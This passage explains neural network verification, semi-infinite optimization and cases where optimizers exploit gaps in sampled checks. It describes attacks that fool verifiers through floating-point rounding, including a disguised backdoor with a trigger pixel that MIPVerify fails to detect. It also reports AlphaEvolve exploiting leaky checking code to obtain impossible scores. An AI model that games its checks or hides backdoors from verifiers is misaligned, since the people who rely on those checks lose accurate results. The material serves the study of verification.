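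| 4 | −0.88 | 1.63 |
| 8 | −0.56 | 1.31 |
| 16 | −0.31 | 1.16 |

Branch-and-bound works like the adaptive bisection in the first section, but it uses these interval bounds. To prove that the output stays below 2, the program first bounds the whole interval and gets 2.5, which is inconclusive. It then cuts the interval at 0.55. The left half has an upper bound of 1, so it needs no further work. The right half still gives 2.5, so the program cuts it in two. The two pieces give 1.63 and 1.25, which completes the proof after five calculations.

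The program can also run the network at a point in each piece to look for a counterexample. If the limit is 0.5, the midpoint of the first interval is a counterexample, because the output there is 1. That midpoint happens to be the bump's peak, 0.55. But even if all the test points miss the bump, the program can't certify a piece containing 0.55, because any valid upper bound for that piece must be at least 1. It keeps splitting until it finds a violation or runs out of time.

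Tighter bounds reduce the splitting needed. For x between 0.75 and 1, all three units are on and their contributions cancel to zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −12.5 to 12.5. A program that stores each unit's output as a formula in x can cancel the terms. For units that may be on or off, it bounds the ReLU above and below with straight lines.

Between 0.5 and 0.6, the first unit is at most 0.9(x − 0.5), and the third is at most 0.1(x − 0.5). The second is at least a(x − 0.55), for any slope a from 0 to 1. Putting these together gives

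f(x) ≤ 25·[(x − 0.5) − 2a(x − 0.55)].

If a is 0 or 1, the right side reaches a maximum of 2.5, no better than before. If a is ½, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.25 for the whole interval, without splitting it. Modern verifiers use gradient methods to choose thousands of such slopes.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver treats each ReLU as two cases, on and off. Three units have eight combinations, but only four can occur here because the units turn on in order. In those cases the output is 0, 25(x − 0.51), 25(0.59 − x) and 0 again. A line segment reaches its maximum at one end, so comparing the values at the ends of each segment shows that the maximum is exactly 1.

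With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical solver has to avoid checking nearly all of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. Its solver lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them as it goes. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times.

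*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents MIPVerify, a verifier that assigns each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, then uses a general-purpose solver to search for values that satisfy all the constraints. MIPVerify first calculates bounds on every unit, so it can replace a unit that is always off with zero and remove the ReLU from one that is always on. It was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer.

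Both are complete verifiers, which means that, given enough time and assuming exact arithmetic, they either prove a property or find a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return no answer, as a single interval calculation did for the limit of 2.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, then explored replacing it with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation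 determine which network is used.

Testers had run an earlier version through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks with continuous inputs. For comparison, a grid of 1.5 million points in five dimensions has only about 17 values per input. They used Reluplex to check ten properties over whole ranges of inputs:

| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
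|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six further properties, each for one network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

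The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, so they may give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the intruder is far away.

The other violation was a real fault. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should have advised either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network gave neither advisory and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

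The 41 proofs for the first property took about 110 hours in total, and one of the single-network proofs took 50 hours. Proof time depends on the size of the input region. For one test input, Reluplex needed six seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.01, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

These properties concern individual advisories. They don't establish that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision, because avoiding one also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested addressing this by combining their method with an existing analysis of safe regions.

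### Where verification stands in 2026

Developers now compare their tools in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 results list 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

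The competition's version of ACAS Xu checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. The other six properties add one problem each, for a total of 186. Three tools solved them all within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. One of them, PyRAT, took about two seconds or less for each of the first 28 problems.

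The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. Its results on other problems show where verification is still difficult:

| Problem set | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 |
| Medium-sized image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 160 |
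| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 |
| Hard cases from networks trained to be easy to verify | 60 | 38 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to a verification problem's difficulty. The VGG-16 problems cover small changes around particular images, some to a single pixel, while the ACAS Xu properties cover broad ranges of flight conditions. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, but they use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

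A verifier is itself a program and can be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a working counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

On the vision transformer problem set, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples from the set, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other problem sets, so its lead is weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

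Another set of 60 problems contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty. PyRAT found only seven but received no penalties. Vibecheck, which finished second overall, found 39 and received no penalties anywhere in the main track. Its developers "vibe-coded" it, meaning they had an AI model write the program from instructions in ordinary language.

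### Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions

Engineers also use neural networks as part of a safety proof. A Lyapunov function is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every motion of the system. Under some technical conditions, finding one proves that the system settles at the target. A barrier function, as in the previous section, proves that the system stays in a safe region. Both can be hard to find by hand, so engineers train a network to serve as the function. Training uses sampled states, but the proof requires the function to meet its conditions at every state.

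Tests on a grid can cover a whole range if a Lipschitz bound limits how much the result can change between grid points. Suppose each step of a system moves it from x to x/2, where the target is 0. The function V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, then falls by |x|/2 per step. V changes by at most 1 per unit of x, and the position after the step changes by at most ½, so the fall in V changes by at most 1 + ½ = 1.5 per unit of x. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, every point in the range is within 0.005 of a grid point, so the fall at each grid point must be at least 1.5 × 0.005 = 0.0075 to guarantee that V doesn't rise anywhere in between.

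The grid points at 0.02 and beyond pass, but those at 0 and 0.01 do not, so the check leaves out everything closer to the target than 0.015. A finer grid shrinks this region but can't remove it, because the fall in V approaches zero at the target. Engineers have to handle the region another way, such as by analyzing a linear approximation of the system there.

Engineers can instead combine the controller, the system's dynamics and the learned function into one network and give it to a verifier. The verifier either proves that the conditions hold throughout a region or returns a state where they fail, which engineers can use to retrain the function.

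Two problem sets in the 2026 competition work this way. In one, a learned function marks a region of the state space as safe, and it must meet two conditions over the entire space. The region must exclude every state that breaks the safety rule, and the system must never leave the region. The systems have between two and six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six of the learned functions correct and finding counterexamples for the other six.

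The other set concerns the stability of a simulated drone. Each problem covers a ring of states where V lies between two values, so these proofs also leave out the target. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove any of the 80 problems, and each proved 68 and found counterexamples for the other 12. The simulation uses a network trained to approximate the drone's original equations of motion, so applying the proofs to those equations would also require a bound on the approximation error.

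### Attacks on rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat the network as a formula in real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. Verifiers also round their own calculations. Reluplex periodically recalculates its equations to limit the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

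Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can find inputs for which the proof is false in practice. They trained image classifiers and used MIPVerify to prove that no small change to a given image would alter its classification. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that its classification is stable.
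2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted variation of this image that comes closest to changing the classification.
3. Add tiny random changes to that variation, staying within the permitted range, and run it on the deployed software. Keep the changes that bring it closer to a different classification.

They tried this on 64 images with each of five implementations of the same network calculations, and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 32 of 64 cases on the fastest implementation for graphics processors, which has larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 of 64 on each of the others. In 18 of the successful cases, the second step alone was enough because the deployed software's results already differed from the verifier's.

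Most of the failures came from MIPVerify running out of time or from rounding differences that worked against the attack. All 82 successes depend on images chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so they don't measure how often the attack would succeed on ordinary images.

The incomplete verifier CROWN was harder to exploit in this way. Its looser bounds act as a margin, and it certified none of the darkened handwritten digits that MIPVerify had accepted. But Jia and Rinard could still exploit it with a network they designed themselves. They set one unit exactly at its threshold, so that it should never turn on. CROWN merged the preceding layers into a single calculation, which rounds differently from running them one by one, and certified the network. On all five implementations, the attack found inputs that turned the unit on.

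Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks in which rounding makes a much larger difference. Arithmetic that keeps about 16 digits rounds 10¹⁷ + 1 to 10¹⁷, so adding 10¹⁷, 1 and −10¹⁷ in that order gives 0, while adding 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1 gives 1. One unit in their network adds three such numbers, and its result decides the classification. The deployed network always adds the 1 last and gets the correct answer, but the solver inside MIPVerify may use a different order.

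The team tested 8,500 settings of the network with three solvers. In every case MIPVerify reported that all inputs belonged to one class, although the network assigned some to the other.

Weights as large as 10¹⁷ are easy to notice, so the team also spread each one over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, weights averaging about 2.1 multiply to a large enough value. The disguised networks fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in more than 90% of cases at the smallest setting, and in every case at larger ones.

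They then attached such a network to a handwritten-digit classifier as a backdoor. The top left pixel is black in every image of the dataset, and an attacker who makes it slightly brighter can trigger any behavior they choose. MIPVerify did not detect the backdoor.

Zombori and colleagues found that a very small random change to the weights defends against their particular attack, which relies on two large numbers canceling exactly. They expect other numerical attacks to get around this defense. Jia and Rinard considered more general remedies:

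- **A safety margin.** One can prove stability for slightly larger changes than necessary. This would stop many attacks, but without a bound on the rounding error it guarantees nothing.
- **Exact arithmetic in the verifier.** This takes a lot of computation, and the proof would still apply only to a deployed network that also calculates exactly.
- **Conservative rounding.** The verifier can round every bound outward far enough to cover the deployed network's errors. But a different chip or a faster algorithm may round differently and invalidate the proof.
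- **Coarser numbers.** If the weights and intermediate values are restricted to widely spaced levels, rounding to the nearest level removes small errors entirely. Methods for training and verifying such networks are less developed.

The 2026 competition adopted a narrower rule for deciding whether a counterexample is real. The organizers run the counterexample on a fixed version of the software, and its input must lie exactly within the permitted range. If the output violates the requirement being checked only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

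## Why does optimization push solutions into the gaps?

The ball in the first section went through the wall when its starting position happened to leave no test point inside the wall. An optimizer chooses the starting position, and everything else about the solution, to lower the cost. If passing through the wall lowers the cost, we should expect the optimizer to find a solution that does so between tests.

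Every safe solution passes the sampled check, but so do some unsafe ones. The optimizer searches for the accepted solution with the lowest objective value. If some accepted unsafe solution has a lower value than every safe one, a successful search must return an unsafe solution. The optimizer doesn't have to be given the locations of the sample points for this to happen, because it only compares objective values.

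Removing sample points enlarges the accepted set further, which can lower the minimum objective value but never raise it. Still's *On Some Topics in Semi-Infinite Programming* (2005) calls this relation "trivial but important". It holds only when one set of sample points contains the other. Halving the spacing keeps all the old points, so it can't admit solutions that were previously rejected. But if adding points moves the old ones, the violation can grow, as it did for Yasintus and Wu's spacecraft.

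Any accepted solution that scores better than the best safe one must break the rule somewhere between the samples. Engineers seldom know the best safe score, but a surprisingly good score is a reason to look there.

### The shortest path around a disc

Suppose a planner has to find the shortest path from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) that stays out of a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Like a string pulled taut around the disc, the shortest path follows a straight line tangent to the disc, an arc along its edge, and another tangent line. Each line is √3 long and the arc covers 60 degrees, so the total length is 2√3 + π/3, or about 4.51.

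Now suppose the checker tests only the waypoints, which may be up to 2 apart. The straight line through the center of the disc passes the check if its waypoints include (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which lie exactly on the disc's edge, and none between them. The line's length is 4.

Chance would almost never produce this path. If waypoints 2 apart started at a random place along the line, one of them would land inside the disc unless two happened to fall exactly on its edge. But an optimizer can get there through small improvements. Suppose it starts with a waypoint at the top of the disc, plus others on the straight lines to either side to respect the spacing limit. If it nudges the top waypoint to the right along the edge, the path gets shorter, and it keeps getting shorter all the way down:

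| Position of the waypoint on the edge | Path length | Deepest cut into the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4.47 | 0.11 |
| 30 degrees past the top | 4.38 | 0.35 |
| 60 degrees past the top | 4.15 | 0.66 |
| 90 degrees past the top, at (1, 0) | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Every path along the way passes the check.

If waypoints can be at most 1 apart, no segment can span the disc, but the optimizer can still replace the arc with a straight chord of length 1. That path is about 4.46 long and cuts 0.13 deep. By Pythagoras, a chord of length s reaches a depth of 1 − √(1 − s²/4), which is roughly s²/8 when s is small. Halving the spacing therefore divides the depth by about four, and the length saved shrinks at the same rate:

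| Chords replacing the arc | Spacing | Path length | Length saved | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.464 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 4.499 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 4.508 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Sharp corners are worse. A segment of length s across the corner of a square can reach a depth of about 0.35s, so halving the spacing only halves the depth. Along a flat wall, straight segments between safe waypoints don't enter it at all.

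Planners for real vehicles produce the same kind of path. Earl and D'Andrea, in *Iterative MILP Methods for Vehicle Control Problems*, planned motions for soccer-playing robots to avoid circular obstacles with as little control effort as possible. With ten evenly spaced check times, the lowest-effort path ran into obstacles between checks. Fifty check times reduced the problem, but each check time in their setup adds six yes-or-no variables per obstacle, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. Nine check times, placed where earlier attempts had collided, were enough to avoid the obstacles.

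Researchers who plan motions this way call the problem corner cutting. The usual remedy, according to *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* (2025), requires neighboring waypoints to lie beyond the same side of the obstacle, which can add a time step at each corner. Some work accepts the cut instead. *Augmented Lagrangian Methods as Layered Control Architectures* (2023) shows a car-like robot whose plotted path appears to cross a rectangular obstacle, and calls the path "indeed feasible" because all the sampled points are outside. The path is feasible for the problem the optimizer solved, but a real car would follow the line between the points.

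A safety margin makes the accepted set smaller than the safe set. For the disc with a spacing of 1, keeping every waypoint at least √1.25 (about 1.118) from the center is enough to keep the whole path out of the disc. A path of length about 4.62 meets this rule. Solving the problem with and without the margin would show that the true shortest length is between 4.46 and 4.62. If the margin is too large, though, there may be no accepted path. Zhang and colleagues warn that this often happens when a program adds the full Lipschitz margin to every constraint.

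### Finitely many variables, infinitely many constraints

Mathematicians call this kind of problem semi-infinite programming. A solution x consists of finitely many numbers, such as the coordinates of the waypoints, but it has to satisfy infinitely many constraints:

minimize f(x), subject to g(x, t) ≥ 0 for every t in T.

Here f is the cost and T is the set of times, positions or inputs that the rule covers. In a finance example from Still, an investor wants the best value that a portfolio can guarantee for every combination of share returns within some range. Testing only a list of scenarios leaves gaps between them, just as checking a planned path only at its waypoints does.

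In a 2007 survey of the field, López and Still give an example in which the optimizer goes to the exact middle of a gap. The solution has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1. The goal is to make x₂ as small as possible while

(x₁ − t)² + x₂ ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to 1.

When t equals x₁, the square is zero, so x₂ can't be negative. The best value of x₂ is therefore zero, and any x₁ allows it. If we test only t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, x₂ can be negative when x₁ lies between tests. At x₁ = 0.05, for example, the nearest tests are 0.05 away, so x₂ can go down to −0.0025. It can go that low only when x₁ is halfway between two tests, so every optimal solution of the sampled problem has x₁ at one of these midpoints, even though the objective doesn't depend on x₁.

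An extra test at 0.05 would remove one of these ten solutions, but the other nine would be just as good as before. Nine extra tests, each in the middle of a different gap, would still leave the tenth gap open and the best cost unchanged. The best cost depends on the largest gap, however many tests there are elsewhere.

López and Still also prove how quickly the sampled problem approaches the true one. If the solutions stay within a bounded region and g varies smoothly, the deepest violation shrinks at least in proportion to the spacing h once h is small enough. The error in the optimal cost does too, provided that some small change to the true solution would relieve all its binding constraints at once. (A constraint binds if g is exactly zero there.)

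The solution itself can converge more slowly than its cost. How slowly depends on how sharply the cost rises for safe solutions near the best one. If it rises in proportion to the distance, the minimum has order one. If it rises only with the square of the distance, as at the bottom of a bowl, the minimum has order two. Still (2001), in *Discretization in semi-infinite programming*, showed that the rate depends on this order and on whether the samples include boundary points of T in a suitable way. These are the guaranteed rates for the error in the solution:

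| Minimum | Any grid | Suitably chosen grid |
|---|---|---|
| Order one | proportional to h | proportional to h² |
| Order two | proportional to √h | proportional to h |

In the slowest case, a hundred times as many samples along one axis make the error only ten times smaller.

Boundary points matter because g can have a nonzero slope there. If g is lowest inside the interval, its slope is zero at that point, so a sample that narrowly misses it has an error proportional to h². If g is lowest at an endpoint, it may still be falling there, and a grid that stops short of the endpoint has an error proportional to h. *Regularized Weighted Chebyshev Approximations for Support Estimation* (2019) proves the faster rate for a statistical estimation problem on an evenly spaced grid. The error in the optimal objective value shrinks in proportion to h², and so does the error in the solution if the minimum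 has order one.

All these rates hold only if the region is bounded, as another example from López and Still shows. Suppose the goal is to make x₁ as small as possible while x₁ + t·x₂ ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to 1. At t = 0 this means x₁ ≥ 0, so the minimum is zero. If the first test is at t = 0.001 instead, the optimizer can set x₂ to a million and x₁ to −1,000 and still pass every test. Increasing x₂ further lets it lower x₁ without limit. A finer grid doesn't help unless it includes t = 0.

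In this example x₂ is the slope of g, so the optimizer controls the Lipschitz bound. The simulated drone in Zhang and colleagues' experiment escaped its cage in the same way, because its speed had no limit. If x₂ could never exceed 1, a first test at 0.001 would keep the violation to at most 0.001.

Refining the grid also adds much more computing time when T has several dimensions. By Still's estimate, the computing time for a linear problem grows roughly with the cube of the number of grid points. Halving the spacing therefore multiplies that time by about 8 if T has one dimension, 64 if it has two and 512 if it has three. NEOS Guide's *Discretization Methods* describes these methods as efficient only when T has few dimensions.

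### When the gaps make no difference

The argument assumes that breaking the safety rule allows a better solution. If the disc were centered at (0, 1.5), the straight path would clear it by half a unit. No other path between the endpoints is shorter, so enlarging the accepted set couldn't produce a better one. In general, if the best solution without the safety rule is already safe, it doesn't matter how sparsely the checker samples. Elango and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they say that waypoint-only methods "invariably" produce violations, although optimal plans for rockets and aircraft usually do reach some limit.

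A solution can also be the best in its neighborhood without touching any limit. Near such a point, Still notes, the problem behaves as if it had no constraints. A local optimizer that starts nearby will stay safe, but a wider search may find a better solution elsewhere that violates a limit between sample points.

An objective that rewards clearance can also keep solutions away from the boundary. Suppose that moving a path out from the disc by x adds x to its length, but the objective also includes a penalty of 0.01/x for being close. The total is lowest at x = 0.1. A segment half a unit long with its endpoints on the boundary would cut into the disc by only 0.03, so a path moved out by 0.1 stays clear even between waypoints.

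A penalty for approaching the disc works only if the path can't avoid it by crossing the disc between waypoints. Suppose the planner applies a penalty of 0.01/x only at the waypoints, where x is the distance from the disc's edge, and waypoints may be 2.2 apart. The straight path through the disc can have waypoints at (−1.1, 0) and (1.1, 0), each 0.1 from the edge. Each adds a penalty of 0.1, bringing the path's total to 4.2. Any path around the disc totals at least 4.51, even before penalties.

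For convex problems, a few well-chosen samples can close the gaps completely. A problem is convex if its objective has no separate valleys and any blend of two safe solutions is also safe. (Avoiding a disc doesn't qualify, because averaging a path above the disc with a path below it can give a path through it.) López and Still cite a theorem that, under certain conditions, a convex problem with n variables has a set of n sample points that gives exactly the right optimal value. For instance, finding the lowest flat ceiling that clears a wavy floor involves one variable, the ceiling's height, and one test at the highest crest is enough. But the theorem only guarantees that such points exist, and finding the highest crest is itself a global search.

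Finally, the search may be too weak to find the bad solution. If a fraction p of all candidates would exploit a flaw, the probability that k random candidates all miss it is (1 − p)^k. Törn uses this formula in *Global Optimization* to decide when a random search can stop. If one candidate in a million is exploitable, the chance of finding one is about 1% with 10,000 candidates, 63% with a million, and above 99.99% with ten million. So a checker can look reliable for years and then fail when someone runs a larger search against it, with no change to the checker or the task.

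### Shallow cuts and rare deep flaws

The chord across the disc is shallow. It occurs at a constraint that the true solution also touches, and almost any competent optimizer will find it, because it lies next to the true solution. More search doesn't make it worse, since no path with a spacing of 1 can get below 4.46. An engineer can predict its depth from the spacing and the curvature, and so cover it with a margin.

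Other violations are large, brief and rare. A candidate might pass through a thin wall at an unusual speed, or set off a numerical error in the simulator that happens only for odd combinations of inputs. Such solutions can be far from any sensible design, so a local optimizer that starts from one may never come near them. A wide search is more likely to find them because it tries many unusual candidates, and it keeps them because a large illegal advantage gives them outstanding scores.

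Finer sampling affects the two very differently. Suppose one candidate in a million contains a deep flaw that lasts a thousandth of the original spacing and beats every safe solution. Suppose also that the flaw is equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the samples, and that the optimizer tries ten million random candidates. The table compares this with the cut across the disc, starting from a spacing of 1:

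| Spacing | Depth of the cut across the disc | Chance that the samples miss a given flaw | Chance that the search finds a flawed solution that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.13 | 99.9% | 99.995% |
| 10 times finer | 0.0013 | 99% | 99.995% |
| 100 times finer | 0.000013 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 times finer | 0.00000013 | 0 | 0 |

Taking a hundred times as many samples makes the cut across the disc about ten thousand times shallower but barely changes the chance of a deep violation. The flaw stays just as deep until the spacing between samples is as short as the flaw, and then at least one sample always lands on it. Until then, an extra margin at the sample points doesn't help, because the solution may be far from the limit at all of them.

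This is consistent with the convergence rates, which apply once the grid is fine enough. If a flaw is very brief, the grid spacing must be shorter than the flaw, and the samples alone don't show how short that is. Baritompa and Stephens proved this limit for searches without outside information.

A speed limit can supply that information. With the Lipschitz bound L from the first section, any violation missed by samples h apart is at most Lh/2 deep. A deep violation can therefore be brief only where L is very large or doesn't exist, as when the simulation allows unlimited speeds or sudden jumps. The limit has to hold for every candidate the optimizer can try, and a limit measured on ordinary designs is weak evidence about the unusual ones that a wide search will favor.

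## Which optimizers have been caught using the gaps?

Researchers who evolve simulated creatures ran into this problem in the 1990s. Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 were bodies of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' own anecdotes, describes Sims's attempt to evolve swimming. The simulator used a simple Euler method, which treats velocities and forces as constant during each time step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors built up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

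The energy comes from how the program updates motion, as a mass on a spring shows. If the program calculates both the new position and the new velocity from their values at the start of the step, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is the mass's oscillation frequency in radians per second and h is the step length in seconds. With steps of one millisecond, a part that swings at 5 radians per second gains about 2.5% more energy per second, which drag in the water would easily absorb. At 50 radians per second, the energy grows twelvefold every second.

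The fault here was integration error, not a missed event. Sims's jumpers exploited a different bug, in the collision code. When two of a creature's body parts touched at the corners in a certain way, an error threw the creature into the air. After Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

### Checkerboards

Structural engineers encountered a version of this problem in the same decade. In topology optimization, a program divides a block into small squares and fills some of them to make the structure as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material. A finite element model estimates the stiffness. In its simplest form, the model calculates displacements only at the corners of the squares and interpolates between them, so the corners are its sample points.

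Optimizers kept returning designs with regions where solid and empty squares alternate like a checkerboard. The solid squares touch only at their corners. A contact with no width can't carry a load, so a real checkerboard would fall apart. In the model, though, two squares that share a corner also share its displacement, so force passes between them as if they were welded together.

Each corner in the checkerboard joins two diagonally opposite solid squares. When the model stretches the pattern evenly, the forces these squares exert on the corner cancel, so every solid square deforms as it would inside a solid sheet. The model therefore gives the checkerboard half the stiffness of a solid sheet, in every direction, for half the material. A real half-empty sheet that is equally stiff in all directions can have at most a quarter of the solid sheet's stiffness. An optimizer that uses the model's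 ratings will thus rate a checkerboard as twice as stiff as the best such material.

Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund traced the checkerboard pattern to this modeling error in 1995. One remedy adds a sample point in the middle of each edge. In a checkerboard, a solid square has only empty space across that edge, so the edge can give way and the rating drops. A more common remedy is a filter that averages over neighboring squares, so that the design can't alternate between solid and empty from one square to the next.

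### Robots that lengthened the time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with few cells and shorter ones for robots with more cells, which it estimated would be less stable.

According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. The time step became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them upward to correct the overlap, which gave the robots extra energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

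We can estimate how much energy a robot can gain this way by treating the ground as a spring of stiffness k. If the time step is h, a cell moving down at speed v can sink up to vh into the ground before the program detects the overlap. Compressing a real spring that far would take ½k(vh)² of the cell's energy. In the simulation, the cell loses no energy on the way in, but the spring still releases that amount on the way out. Doubling the time step therefore quadruples the possible gain.

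The design of these robots widened the gap, unlike the ball, which happened to cross a wall between two tests. The margin Lh/2 from the first section assumes a known step h, so an engineer who calculated it from a typical robot's step would have had the wrong margin for the robots that evolution selected. The optimizer controlled h here, whereas in López and Still's example of unlimited violations it controlled L, the speed of change.

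The team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the time-step formula. The minimum size matters because it caps the time step that any robot can obtain.

### Ramps through walls

In 2019 OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to use the ramps to climb over the hiders' walls. Some hiders then learned to push the ramps through the arena's outer wall, which left the seekers nothing to climb.

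OpenAI attributed the ramp's passage through the wall to the contact physics of its simulator, MuJoCo, which leaves at least two explanations. MuJoCo looks for contacts only at its time steps, so a ramp that moved fast enough could have passed through the wall between steps, which is called tunneling. But MuJoCo also treats contacts as slightly soft, so objects that push against each other hard enough will overlap. A steady shove at the right angle might therefore force a ramp through the wall even if the program detected the contact at every step. Only tunneling would involve a gap between sample points. A log of contacts could distinguish the two, since a ramp that tunneled would never have registered contact with the middle of the wall. Without such a log, the case is weak evidence that optimizers exploit sampling gaps, though it does show that reinforcement learning finds faults in a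 physics engine.

### AlphaEvolve and its checkers

The best-documented recent cases come from mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs, scores the results with a user-supplied checker, and builds on the best ones. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying it to 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of them and matched it in 36.

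For most problems, each program that AlphaEvolve wrote had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for the best mathematical object it could find. Each program might try millions of candidates, so a run with thousands of programs can put billions of candidates through the checker. By the formula in the previous section, a search of that size will probably find a flaw that affects one candidate in a million.

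Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. One of their examples is a checker that tests a condition such as positivity only at discrete points. Terence Tao, a member of the team, wrote in the blog post *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (5 November 2025) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's checking code.

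The first problem asks for a function f that overlaps well with shifted copies of itself. Each shift t from 0 to 1 gives an integral of f(x)f(x + t) over x. The score is the smallest of these integrals divided by the square of the total integral of f. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411.

The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their checker estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score. The team did not publish these functions, but 0.1 + sin²(100πx) shows how this can work. Its average is 0.6, but a program that samples it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on gets 0.1 every time. A score that divides by the square of this estimate can be 36 times too high.

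Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of equal width. For such a function, the integral changes linearly as the shift goes from one multiple of the step width to the next, so it always reaches its lowest value at a multiple. Checking a finite list of shifts would therefore close the gap completely. The restriction need not prevent the search from finding good functions. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve used a function with 50,000 steps to raise a lower bound from the previous best of about 0.902 to 0.961.

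**Positivity.** Another problem concerns the uncertainty principle, which limits how tightly one can confine both a function and its Fourier transform. The score depends on the last point where the function changes sign, after which it must never be negative. The team had AlphaEvolve look for functions with several double roots, where the curve touches zero and turns back up.

A sampled check can easily miss a sign change near a double root. Near a double root at r, the function is approximately c(x − r)². If a small error lowers the curve by δ, the curve becomes negative over an interval 2√(δ/c) wide. With c = 1 and an error of one trillionth, that interval is two millionths wide, and a checker that samples every thousandth would hit it about once in 500 tries. If the checker misses the interval, it puts the last sign change much too far in, and the resulting bound is false.

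Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point checker, which they describe as leaky, with a slower one that uses exact fractions. With exact coefficients, a program can count a polynomial's roots in any interval without sampling the curve. AlphaEvolve's best bound in this family was about 0.3216. That was competitive with earlier published work, but other mathematicians had already announced a bound of 0.3102.

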